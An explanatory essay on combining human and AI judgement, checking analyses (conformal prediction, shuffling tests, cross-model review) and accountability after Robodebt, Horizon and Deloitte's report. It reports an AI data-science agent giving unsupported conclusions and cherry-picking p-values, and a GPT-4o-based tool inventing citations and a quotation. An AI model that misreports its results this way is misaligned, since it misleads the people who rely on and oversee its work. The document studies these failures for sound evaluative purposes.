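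A second arrangement lets the machine decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the others to a person. Suppose a machine has high confidence in 70 cases out of 100 and gets 68 of them right, but gets only 18 of the other 30 right. Alone, it scores 86. If a person takes over those 30 and gets 24 right, the total rises to 92, but if the person gets only 15 right, it falls to 83. As with overrides, the person improves the result only by being more accurate than the machine on the cases they decide, but here the machine selects those cases. Letting it do so helps only if its confidence is a good guide to its errors, and nobody will notice the two mistakes among the 70 high-confidence cases unless someone also checks a sample of those cases.

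Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate how such a system would perform on one type of lung abnormality. The most accurate version made better decisions than radiologists reading every case, and saved about $4.90 of the $10 that each reading cost. When missing an abnormality was very harmful, the best policy sent about half of the cases to radiologists, who did better in most of those cases without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, showing them the prediction would have been better far more often.

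These are calculations, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the hard cases. The Swedish breast-screening trial had good results with a milder version, in which the software's risk score could remove a mammogram's second reading but never its first.

In the third arrangement, people supply information and a rule combines it. The regression on doctors' biopsy notes in the Hodgkin's disease study is an early example. In the more recent X-ray experiment, a simple formula combined the AI's score with the probability a radiologist had given without seeing that score. It reached an AUC of 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists' knowledge therefore added useful information, even though they had failed to improve on the AI when they combined the information themselves.

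The researchers calculated that figure after the experiment too. In a working system, radiologists who knew that a formula would adjust their answers might start to exaggerate them. Somebody must also be able to account for facts the formula lacks, such as a broken leg, either by adding a new input or by overruling the formula in cases agreed beforehand.

Broader evidence on dividing the work is still limited. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and the AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that split the work did significantly better, relative to the stronger of the person and the AI, than combinations that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

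## How can the correctness of an analysis be checked?

An analysis is correct if the data are right, the code does what the analyst intended, the method suits the question and the conclusion follows from the results. A reviewer needs a different check for each of these conditions.

### Four questions about one claim

Suppose a hospital claims that one of its wards causes more readmissions than the others. The ward discharged 1,000 patients last year, and 180 of them (18%) were back in hospital within 30 days. The other wards discharged 9,000 patients, of whom 12% came back.

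To find out whether the data are right, somebody has to compare the records with their source. A nurse reads the files of the 180 patients and finds that 20 had returned for treatment planned before they left. The other wards don't record such visits as readmissions, so this ward's rate should be 16%.

A programmer can work out the answer for a small made-up table by hand and check whether the code gives the same result. One of the made-up patients changes wards during her stay, and the code assigns her readmission to the ward that admitted her instead of the one that discharged her. Correcting this moves ten readmissions to other wards and lowers the rate to 15%. The faulty code had run without an error message, as code with serious mistakes often does. In *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a system of AI agents for climate research, agents must therefore send reviewers the minimum, mean and maximum of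 their results along with the code, so that absurd values stand out.

Judging whether the method suits the question requires knowledge of the subject. A doctor would point out that frail patients return more often wherever they are treated. If 20% of frail patients and 10% of others return, and a fifth of patients on the other wards are frail, those wards will have a return rate of 12%. Two-fifths of the patients on this ward are frail, so its rate would be 14% even if its care were just as good. It is therefore fairer to compare the ward's actual rate of 15% with 14% than with 12%.

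The last step is to check the conclusion. The ward had 150 readmissions, compared with the 140 expected for its mix of patients. Chance typically moves such a total up or down by about 11, so ten extra readmissions are no evidence that the ward is doing anything wrong. Even a large gap would not prove that the ward caused the extra readmissions, because its patients may differ from others in ways nobody recorded, such as whether they have help at home.

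Fixing only the code would have left the ward's rate at 17%, and the hospital's claim would still have looked sound.

### What a proof can cover

A test on ten made-up patients shows only that the code works for those ten. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. The hospital's specification might count a patient as readmitted if they return within 30 days, and assign the readmission to the ward that discharged them. A proof would rule out the mistake about wards. But this specification doesn't cover planned returns, so a program that wrongly counted them as readmissions would still meet it.

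Someone therefore has to check the specification by other means. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that adding more AI reviewers of software does not help if they all judge the program against the same faulty specification.

Statisticians can also prove how often a prediction interval will contain the true value. Conformal prediction provides this guarantee for any model. Suppose the hospital has a model that predicts how many days each patient will stay. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose records were not used to train the model and calculates how far off each prediction was. For 90% coverage, it uses the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 3 days and the model predicts a stay of 7 days for a new patient, the interval runs from 4 to 10 days.

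The proof is short. If the new patient resembles the past ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 errors. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, and in that case it is no larger than the 90th smallest past error. With $n$ past cases and an acceptable miss rate of $\alpha$, the hospital should use the error in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

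where the brackets mean rounding up.

This argument holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model makes larger errors and so has wider intervals. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), the only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new patient could just as well have been one of the 99. A new treatment that sends people home sooner would violate this assumption.

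The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 past patients the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital has only one set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of the coverage that a single set provides. Coverage is usually between 83% and 95% with 99 past patients, and between 88% and 92% with 999.

A more serious problem is that coverage can differ between groups of patients, and a larger sample doesn't solve it. Suppose a fifth of patients are frail, and the intervals contain the true length of stay for only 70% of them but for 95% of the others. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the intervals are wrong for three in ten frail patients. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that, without further assumptions, only infinitely wide intervals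 can guarantee the same coverage for every kind of patient. The hospital can still choose a group in advance and calibrate on that group alone, for example with 99 past frail patients.

None of this would settle the claim about what would have happened to the same patients on another ward, because the intervals cover only how long patients stay.

### Data with a known answer

An analyst can test a method on simulated patients, because whoever writes the simulation decides the true answer. In a simulated hospital where the wards have no effect but one has twice the usual share of frail patients, a simple comparison would show a gap of two percentage points. A comparison that adjusts for frailty would show none on average. The analyst should also simulate a ward that does add three points, since a method that never detects an effect would pass the first test.

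A simulation contains only the complications its author thought of. If patients without help at home return to hospital more often and the simulation leaves this out, a method that also leaves it out will still pass the test.

Shuffling the real data avoids some of this guesswork. The analyst repeats the analysis many times, each time randomly reassigning patients to wards to remove any effect of the ward. She shuffles frail patients separately from the rest to preserve each ward's share of them. In the example, about one shuffle in five would give the ward at least 150 readmissions, so its real total is unremarkable. Shuffling can also expose a faulty analysis. If it finds a statistically significant effect in 30% of shuffles, when chance should produce one in about 5%, the method or the code is wrong.

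In an independent reanalysis, a second analyst starts from the same question and raw data without seeing the first analyst's code or result. Rerunning the original code would repeat its mistake about wards, but new code would probably give a different count, which would lead someone to the mistake. Both analysts would still miss the planned returns if neither read the patients' files. They might also disagree because they made different choices, as the AI agents with opposite beliefs about immigration did in reports that mostly passed review. A disagreement is a reason to look further, and the m-value can measure how unusual each result is.

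### Sanity checks for AI agents

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. They gave it 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each real dataset 100 times. It also analysed 100 versions in which the researchers had shuffled every column separately, so that no relationships between columns remained.

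In both sets of runs, the researchers made changes that should not affect an experienced analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced or mixed up the column names, or prefaced the question with a strong opinion that the answer was yes or no. A well-founded "yes" should remain after these changes but disappear when the data are shuffled.

The researchers turned this into two tests. In the "Yes check", the average score on the real data has to be significantly above 50. In the "Overlap check", the scores on real data must differ clearly from those on shuffled data. The overlap is

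$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),\, f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\big)\,dx,$$

where each $f$ is the distribution of scores. It is 0 if the two distributions have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical, and the researchers set the limit at 0.2. The table shows six of the 11 questions.

| Question | Average score, real data | Average score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
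| Do better-looking instructors get better ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | Neither |
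| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 21 | 30 | 0.75 | Neither |

Of the 11 questions, five passed both checks, five passed neither and the one about schools passed only the first. The agent usually answered "no" on the five that passed neither, so failing both checks does not mean it was wrong. But at least one run on every question gave a "yes", so a user who ran the agent once could have received an unsupported "yes".

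The agent sometimes reported strong effects even in shuffled data. In one run, its two tests of whether parents have fewer affairs gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of a relationship, but it scored the answer at 80. In other runs, it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

An agent could not judge the stability of a conclusion well enough to replace these checks. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each analysis and estimate how many of 100 reruns would give a higher score. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data.

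The checks have weaknesses too. The question about schools would have passed both checks if the limit had been 0.3. Most verdicts settled within ten runs, but the one on mortgages took about 100. More importantly, shuffling every column also removes misleading relationships, such as the one between the ward and frailty. An agent that ignored frailty could accept the hospital's claim on the real data and reject it on the shuffled data, passing both checks with the wrong answer.

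### Can one machine check another?

Running the same agent again is an easy check, but it can miss an error that recurs in every run, as when Claude repeatedly left the same 184 eyes out of the Moorfields analysis. Different models can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions that had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

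When language models agree on a wrong answer, it is partly because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models. The remaining agreement averaged about 14% of the maximum possible. It was about half as high between models that wrote very differently as between models that wrote alike, so a user who wants a second opinion may do better to choose a model that writes differently than one that comes from a different maker.

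Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much information a panel of models provides when its members share errors. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, however, which favours the humans wherever the sentences were ambiguous.

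Models can share an error because they have learned the same convention. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were all wrong on 6 of 198 science questions. On one of these questions, they all gave the energy of a reaction per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

A reviewer reads an existing answer rather than answering the same question separately. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though they weren't told which answers were their own. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude plus one by another model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair,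 so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The records of Claude's reviews were also incomplete, so this is weak evidence.

Shared errors do the most damage when models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. When reviewers list suspected errors instead, only one of them has to notice each mistake. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models looked for faults in data-analysis tasks that human experts had already corrected. The best model identified 13 of the 24 known faults, and the five together identified 20.

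Longer lists of suspected errors also contain more false alarms. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts designed to find as many errors as possible led models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A person then has to work out which alarms are real.

A model can also run code to test a calculation directly instead of relying on its own judgement. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could run code and use other tools. For mathematical errors, the share rose from 55% to 71%. For more general faults, such as a conclusion that contradicted the results, it stayed about the same (58% by reading alone and 56% with tools). Running code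 seems to help where a calculation can expose the error, although each percentage is based on only about 45 errors.

The choice of model made a larger difference. With the same detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of all errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 37%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

### How many errors people find

Human reviewers also miss many errors. The medical journal *BMJ* sent over 600 of its reviewers papers that contained nine deliberate major errors. They found 2.6 to 3 of the nine on average, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, and nearly a quarter found at most one, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. Peer reviewers also seldom have the data or the code, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* notes, so they usually cannot answer the first two of the four questions about an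 analysis.

People who can see the formulas or the code often find more errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) describes a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, a researcher on spreadsheet errors, in which individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises a 1997 study of program code in which individuals found 23% of the errors and teams found 44%.

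People also tend to miss the same errors as each other. If each person had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, a team of three would find 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). Panko's teams found 83%, probably because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

AI reviewers' results vary as widely as those of human reviewers. In *ProReviewer* (2026), several AI systems found only 15% to 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, partly because they overlooked inconsistent numbers and mistakes about which variable caused which. These results can't show whether people or machines are better reviewers, because the two groups were tested on different errors.

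### When checking costs less than redoing

Checking a result takes little effort when a reviewer can test it without repeating the work behind it. A reviewer can check a count on ten made-up patients by hand in minutes, but judging whether to adjust for frailty takes much the same thought as planning the analysis.

Reading every formula can also take nearly as long as writing it. In Panko's experiment, students took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with about 20 unique formulas, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008). At that pace, 400 unique formulas would take 15 hours. The finance professionals in the earlier speed comparison needed about 18 hours to build a whole model.

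Redoing an analysis can still be worth the extra time if it exposes more errors, and the break-even calculation from the speed comparison shows when. Suppose reading takes 2 hours and finds 60% of serious errors, an independent reanalysis takes 20 hours and finds 90%, and one analysis in ten contains such an error. Reading alone saves 18 hours but misses an error in 4% of analyses instead of 1%, so the reanalysis is better if avoiding a missed error is worth more than 18/0.03, or 600, hours of work. The hospital could reasonably rely on a careful reading before it puts the readmission figures in a monthly report, but it should have the analysis redone before it closes the ward.

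AI agents can redo an analysis for a few dollars. If the new result differs from the old one, a person knows where to start looking. The hospital learns less if the results agree, since both may contain the same error, so someone should still compare a sample of the records with the patients' files.

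## Who answers for a wrong result?

Even careful checks miss some errors, so people will sometimes lose money, a job or their freedom because of a wrong result. An AI system has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose, so people and organisations have to be accountable.

### Who can vouch for a result

Suppose an insurer buys a fraud model from a software company. An outside firm audits the model, and the insurer's chief actuary signs a statement that it is fit for use. The model then flags an honest customer's claim, and the insurer refuses to pay. Six parties might have vouched for that result or may have to judge it later.

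| Party | What it can know | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's design, training data and test results, but seldom how it performs on this insurer's customers | Sales, and damages if the contract or the law allows them |
| Deploying organisation (the insurer) | Its own customers, their complaints and some later outcomes | Refunds, fines and customers |
| Professional who signs | Whatever he or she has actually checked | A licence, a reputation or a job |
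| Auditor | The records the insurer hands over and the results of its own tests | Fees and reputation, sometimes damages |
| Regulator | Complaints and reports from many firms, usually in summary | Public trust, but rarely money |
| Court | The evidence that the two sides present, often years later | Authority, if a higher court reverses it |

The insurer is in the best position to notice that the model is going wrong, because it receives the complaints. It may have little reason to look. If it wrongly refuses a €1,000 claim, it keeps €1,000. If one wronged customer in five complains and gets the money, the insurer still gains €800 per mistake on average. In general, if a mistake costs the victim $L$ and a share $s$ of victims win redress, the organisation bears the full cost of its mistakes only when each successful complaint costs it

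$$D = \frac{L}{s}.$$

In the example, that is €5,000, five times the claim. An insurer that only pays back what it owed loses nothing by being wrong, unless customers hear about it and leave.

A company may be careless even when it bears the full loss from a mistake. Knight Capital was risking its own money, but nobody checked its software installation. When other people bear the loss, though, a fault can continue for years after it has been pointed out, as two public scandals show.

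### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple formula to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient could not explain why, the scheme used income averaging, which meant dividing the annual figure by 26 and treating the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

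Take someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and drew benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging makes it look as though they earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. Suppose the benefit was $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200. The person was entitled to the full $600, but the formula gives

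$$600 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 200) = 200.$$

The government would therefore demand back $400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,200, from someone who had reported everything correctly. The tax record and the arithmetic are accurate, but the calculation wrongly assumes a steady income, which people who move in and out of work are least likely to have.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in 2022, found that the scheme's use of income averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. The government sent debt notices without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*. Recipients who disagreed had to prove the formula wrong, which could mean finding payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. The government had powers to ask employers for the same information,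 and its staff had often done so before Robodebt.

Criticism was widespread by the end of 2016, but the government went on raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reported that the commission heard officials had ignored questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, set aside debts in individual cases because averaging could not prove them. The department did not appeal, so the issue did not reach a court that could have settled it for everyone. A recipient, Deanna Amato, later brought a case in the Federal Court, which ruled her debt unlawful in 2019 after the government conceded.

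By then the government had wrongly taken more than $750 million from 381,000 people. In 2020 it agreed to a settlement worth $1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million. Taxpayers also paid for the mistake, because the scheme cost $971 million and saved only $406 million, according to InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023). Ministers had expected it to save $4.7 billion.

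The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and, in a sealed chapter, recommended further action against individuals (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

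### Horizon

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most branches of the British Post Office, a state-owned company. In 1999 the Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese company Fujitsu. Faults in the software made it look as though money was missing from some branches. BCS (2025), the professional body for IT in Britain, reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, many of them for theft or false accounting.

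A change in the law of England and Wales made these prosecutions easier. Under section 69 of a 1984 act, anyone who relied on a computer record in court had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted in 1995 on dropping this rule. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*. The repeal took effect in 2000, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

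Presuming that a computer was working correctly can convict innocent people even if the computer is usually right, because a court sees only the cases where the figures look wrong. Suppose the Post Office has 10,000 branches, and in any year its Horizon accounting system wrongly shows a large shortfall in 0.1% of them, while somebody steals from another 0.2%. Horizon is right about 99.9% of branches, but 10 of the 30 that show a shortfall have lost nothing. If the Post Office prosecutes all 30 sub-postmasters and the courts trust the computer, a third of the people convicted are innocent.

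To escape conviction, sub-postmasters had to produce evidence of a fault in Horizon, but the Post Office held that evidence. It knew of bugs in the system and did not disclose them, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. The defence of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster convicted in 2010, asked several times for more information about the system and did not get it, according to infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*. Each conviction made Horizon look more reliable at the next trial.

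According to Computer Weekly's figures, convictions averaged six a year before Horizon and rose more than eightfold afterwards. The new system could have been exposing old thefts or reporting thefts that never happened. The Post Office acted on the first explanation without properly ruling out the second.

In December 2019 the High Court found in favour of more than 550 sub-postmasters who had sued the Post Office. *Resolving disputes through computer evidence* (Bentham's Gaze, 2019) describes the judgment. The sub-postmasters settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions with a special act. Taxpayers paid over £100 million for the Post Office's defence, and they also fund most of the compensation. Fujitsu told MPs in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute to the compensation.

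People still disagree about how much the presumption was to blame. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no rule about computers would stop someone from misleading a court. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (2024) likewise argues that proper disclosure would have prevented them. On the other side, a barrister writing in Computer Weekly notes that the Post Office did not have to show that Horizon was reliable until 2019, and then failed to do so. The two explanations are compatible, because prosecutors who only have to disclose known faults have a reason not to look for more, and requiring them to prove that the system works would force them to look.

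### Computer evidence in court today

The British presumption still appears to be in force. The Ministry of Justice asked for expert views in January 2025. It suggested treating evidence that a device merely records, such as a text message or a photograph, separately from evidence that software generates (Mayer Brown, 2025). Horizon's figures would count as software-generated. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposes three levels of scrutiny and would make the prosecution prove that a system is reliable. The ministry is worried about delays, since a large share of prosecutions depend on some kind of computer evidence.

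In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed to abolish the presumption. Their amendment would have required courts to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable before admitting it, unless it was unchallenged or could not reasonably be challenged. They withdrew the amendment after talks with a minister who preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their criminal courts have not ground to a halt. The bill became law in April. In September the ministry still listed *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) as a closed call for evidence, with no outcome.

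In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert witness to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. But the rule doesn't clearly apply when somebody presents a machine's output without an expert, for example through a police employee who ran a facial recognition search but doesn't know how the software works. A proposed Rule 707 would require whoever offers such evidence to show that it meets the same standards.

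The judges' committee responsible for the rule received more than 70 written comments. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases, while the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead yet. Its revised draft, printed in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and would give the other side notice. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for at least three years.

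The revision also narrows the rule from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence, which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Many people had complained that the original wording was too broad. But an accounting system that adds up a branch's transactions would probably fall outside the new definition, so the rule might not have helped the defendants in a case like Horizon.

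### What the law requires in advance

Other rules apply before anyone goes to court. Most of them govern how an organisation makes or supervises a decision, but don't cover whether the decision is right.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | What it assures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that makes the decision | Avoid fully automated decisions with serious effects, or rely on an exception and provide safeguards | Procedure |
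| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The developer of a high-risk system | Design it so that people can understand, overrule and stop it | Procedure |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation that uses the system | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | Procedure |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | The bank | Have independent people test each model and compare its predictions with outcomes | Procedure, and partly correctness |

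The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a national law permits. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review of the decision and contest it.

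Organisations could once avoid answering for a wrong result by splitting the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor credit score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained how SCHUFA calculated the number. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable account of how the system used their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. An applicant may spot a wrong address or somebody else's debt in such an account, but she can't tell from it whether people with her score default as often as the agency believes.

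The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to make effective human oversight possible, and mentions the danger that people will rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

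The act would probably not have covered Robodebt, even though reclaiming benefits is on its list of high-risk uses. The act's introductory text excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's division by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, because it depends on how an organisation reaches a decision, however simple the software is.

A new EU directive on defective products comes closer to making developers pay. It treats software as a product, and countries must apply it from December 2026. If a company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective, which is nearly the opposite of the rule the sub-postmasters faced. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data. A false debt or a refused loan is a purely financial loss, so the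 victim would need another basis for a claim.

American bank supervisors ask more directly whether a model is right. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, did not build it and have enough influence to get it changed. They also told banks to compare predictions with what later happened. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of loans will default and 4% do, the bank has to find out why. These checks can't guarantee that a model is right, because defaults take years to appear and a bank never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid. The guidance also protects the bank from losses more than it protects the applicant from a wrong refusal. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told smaller banks that they could do less, and said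 it was considering wider changes. The 2011 guidance is therefore a better guide to the method than to what supervisors expect today.

### Does human oversight only make a bad system look acceptable?

Many of these rules rely on a person who can step in. Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this reliance is a mistake. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

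He argues that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require. They can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections often make matters worse, as the evidence on overrides suggests. He concludes that the policies give false reassurance. An agency can buy a faulty system, place an official in front of it and tell the public that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the official. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

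Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case and approve or reject it.

One reply is that a human reviewer can be useful without improving accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several jobs a person might do, such as giving reasons, treating someone with respect or slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to state which of these jobs the reviewer is meant to do. For example, a Robodebt official who listened to someone explain that they had been unemployed since January would have been useful even if officials estimated income no better than a formula.

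Oversight can also be improved. Some bail judges seem to have improved on their algorithm, and the radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial worked well with theirs. Green could accept both examples, since researchers measured the results in each case, as he wants agencies to do.

Institutions fail too, which is a harder problem for Green. Robodebt ran for three years after criticism became widespread, despite ministers, lawyers, an ombudsman and a critical press. A department that could ignore its own legal advice could also write a persuasive justification for an algorithm. The experiment would be the hardest part of Green's proposal to evade. An agency could mix 50 recommendations it knows are wrong into its officials' ordinary work and count how many they stop. If they stop only 15, the agency should not tell the public that a human will catch the machine's mistakes.

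### What a professional signature adds

In 2025 the Australian branch of Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, reviewed the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The government paid about A$440,000 for the report and published it in July. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent works. It also contained an invented quotation from a judgment in the Amato case, which had ended Robodebt.

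In October, Deloitte published a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The new reference list had 127 entries, down from 141. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee but maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

Deloitte's name on the report had not ensured that anyone looked up the references, which would have taken an afternoon at most. An outsider with no duty to check them did so, and he could only because the government had published the report.

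The signature did give the department somebody to complain to. The department had a contract with a firm that had a reputation to protect, and within three months it got a correction, a disclosure and a partial refund. If it had asked the language model directly for the same review, it would have got the false references for a few dollars and could have held only its own staff responsible. But the refund went to the department, and if the report had led it to penalise people wrongly, they would have needed to make a separate claim.

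A signature can make a result more reliable if the signatory has to test the analysis before signing. An actuary who signs after testing a fraud model on a sample of last year's claims is reporting what she found. If she signs because the developer's brochure looks convincing, she accepts the blame for any errors without having checked for them.

### How often people answer for their own errors

People don't always face consequences for their mistakes, and a fair comparison with machines has to take that into account. In England and the United States, a person harmed by a judge's wrong decision can appeal but normally can't sue the judge for damages. A peer reviewer who overlooks a serious error in a paper is usually anonymous and faces no penalty. The bail judges who did worse than an algorithm mostly had no way of knowing it, and neither did anyone who might have held them to account.

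Medicine has stronger rules, but few of the people harmed use them. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) compared about 30,000 hospital records from New York in 1984 with legal claims. Reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligent care. Eight of them had made a claim, or about 1.5% after weighting. For another 39 claims, the reviewers found no negligent injury in the patient's records. The data are old and come from one state, and the reviewers' judgements were uncertain, but the results suggest that the risk of being sued is only loosely related to actual mistakes. If only 1.5% of patients injured by negligence make a claim, a hospital would have to pay each claimant more than 60 times the harm done to bear the full cost of its negligence.

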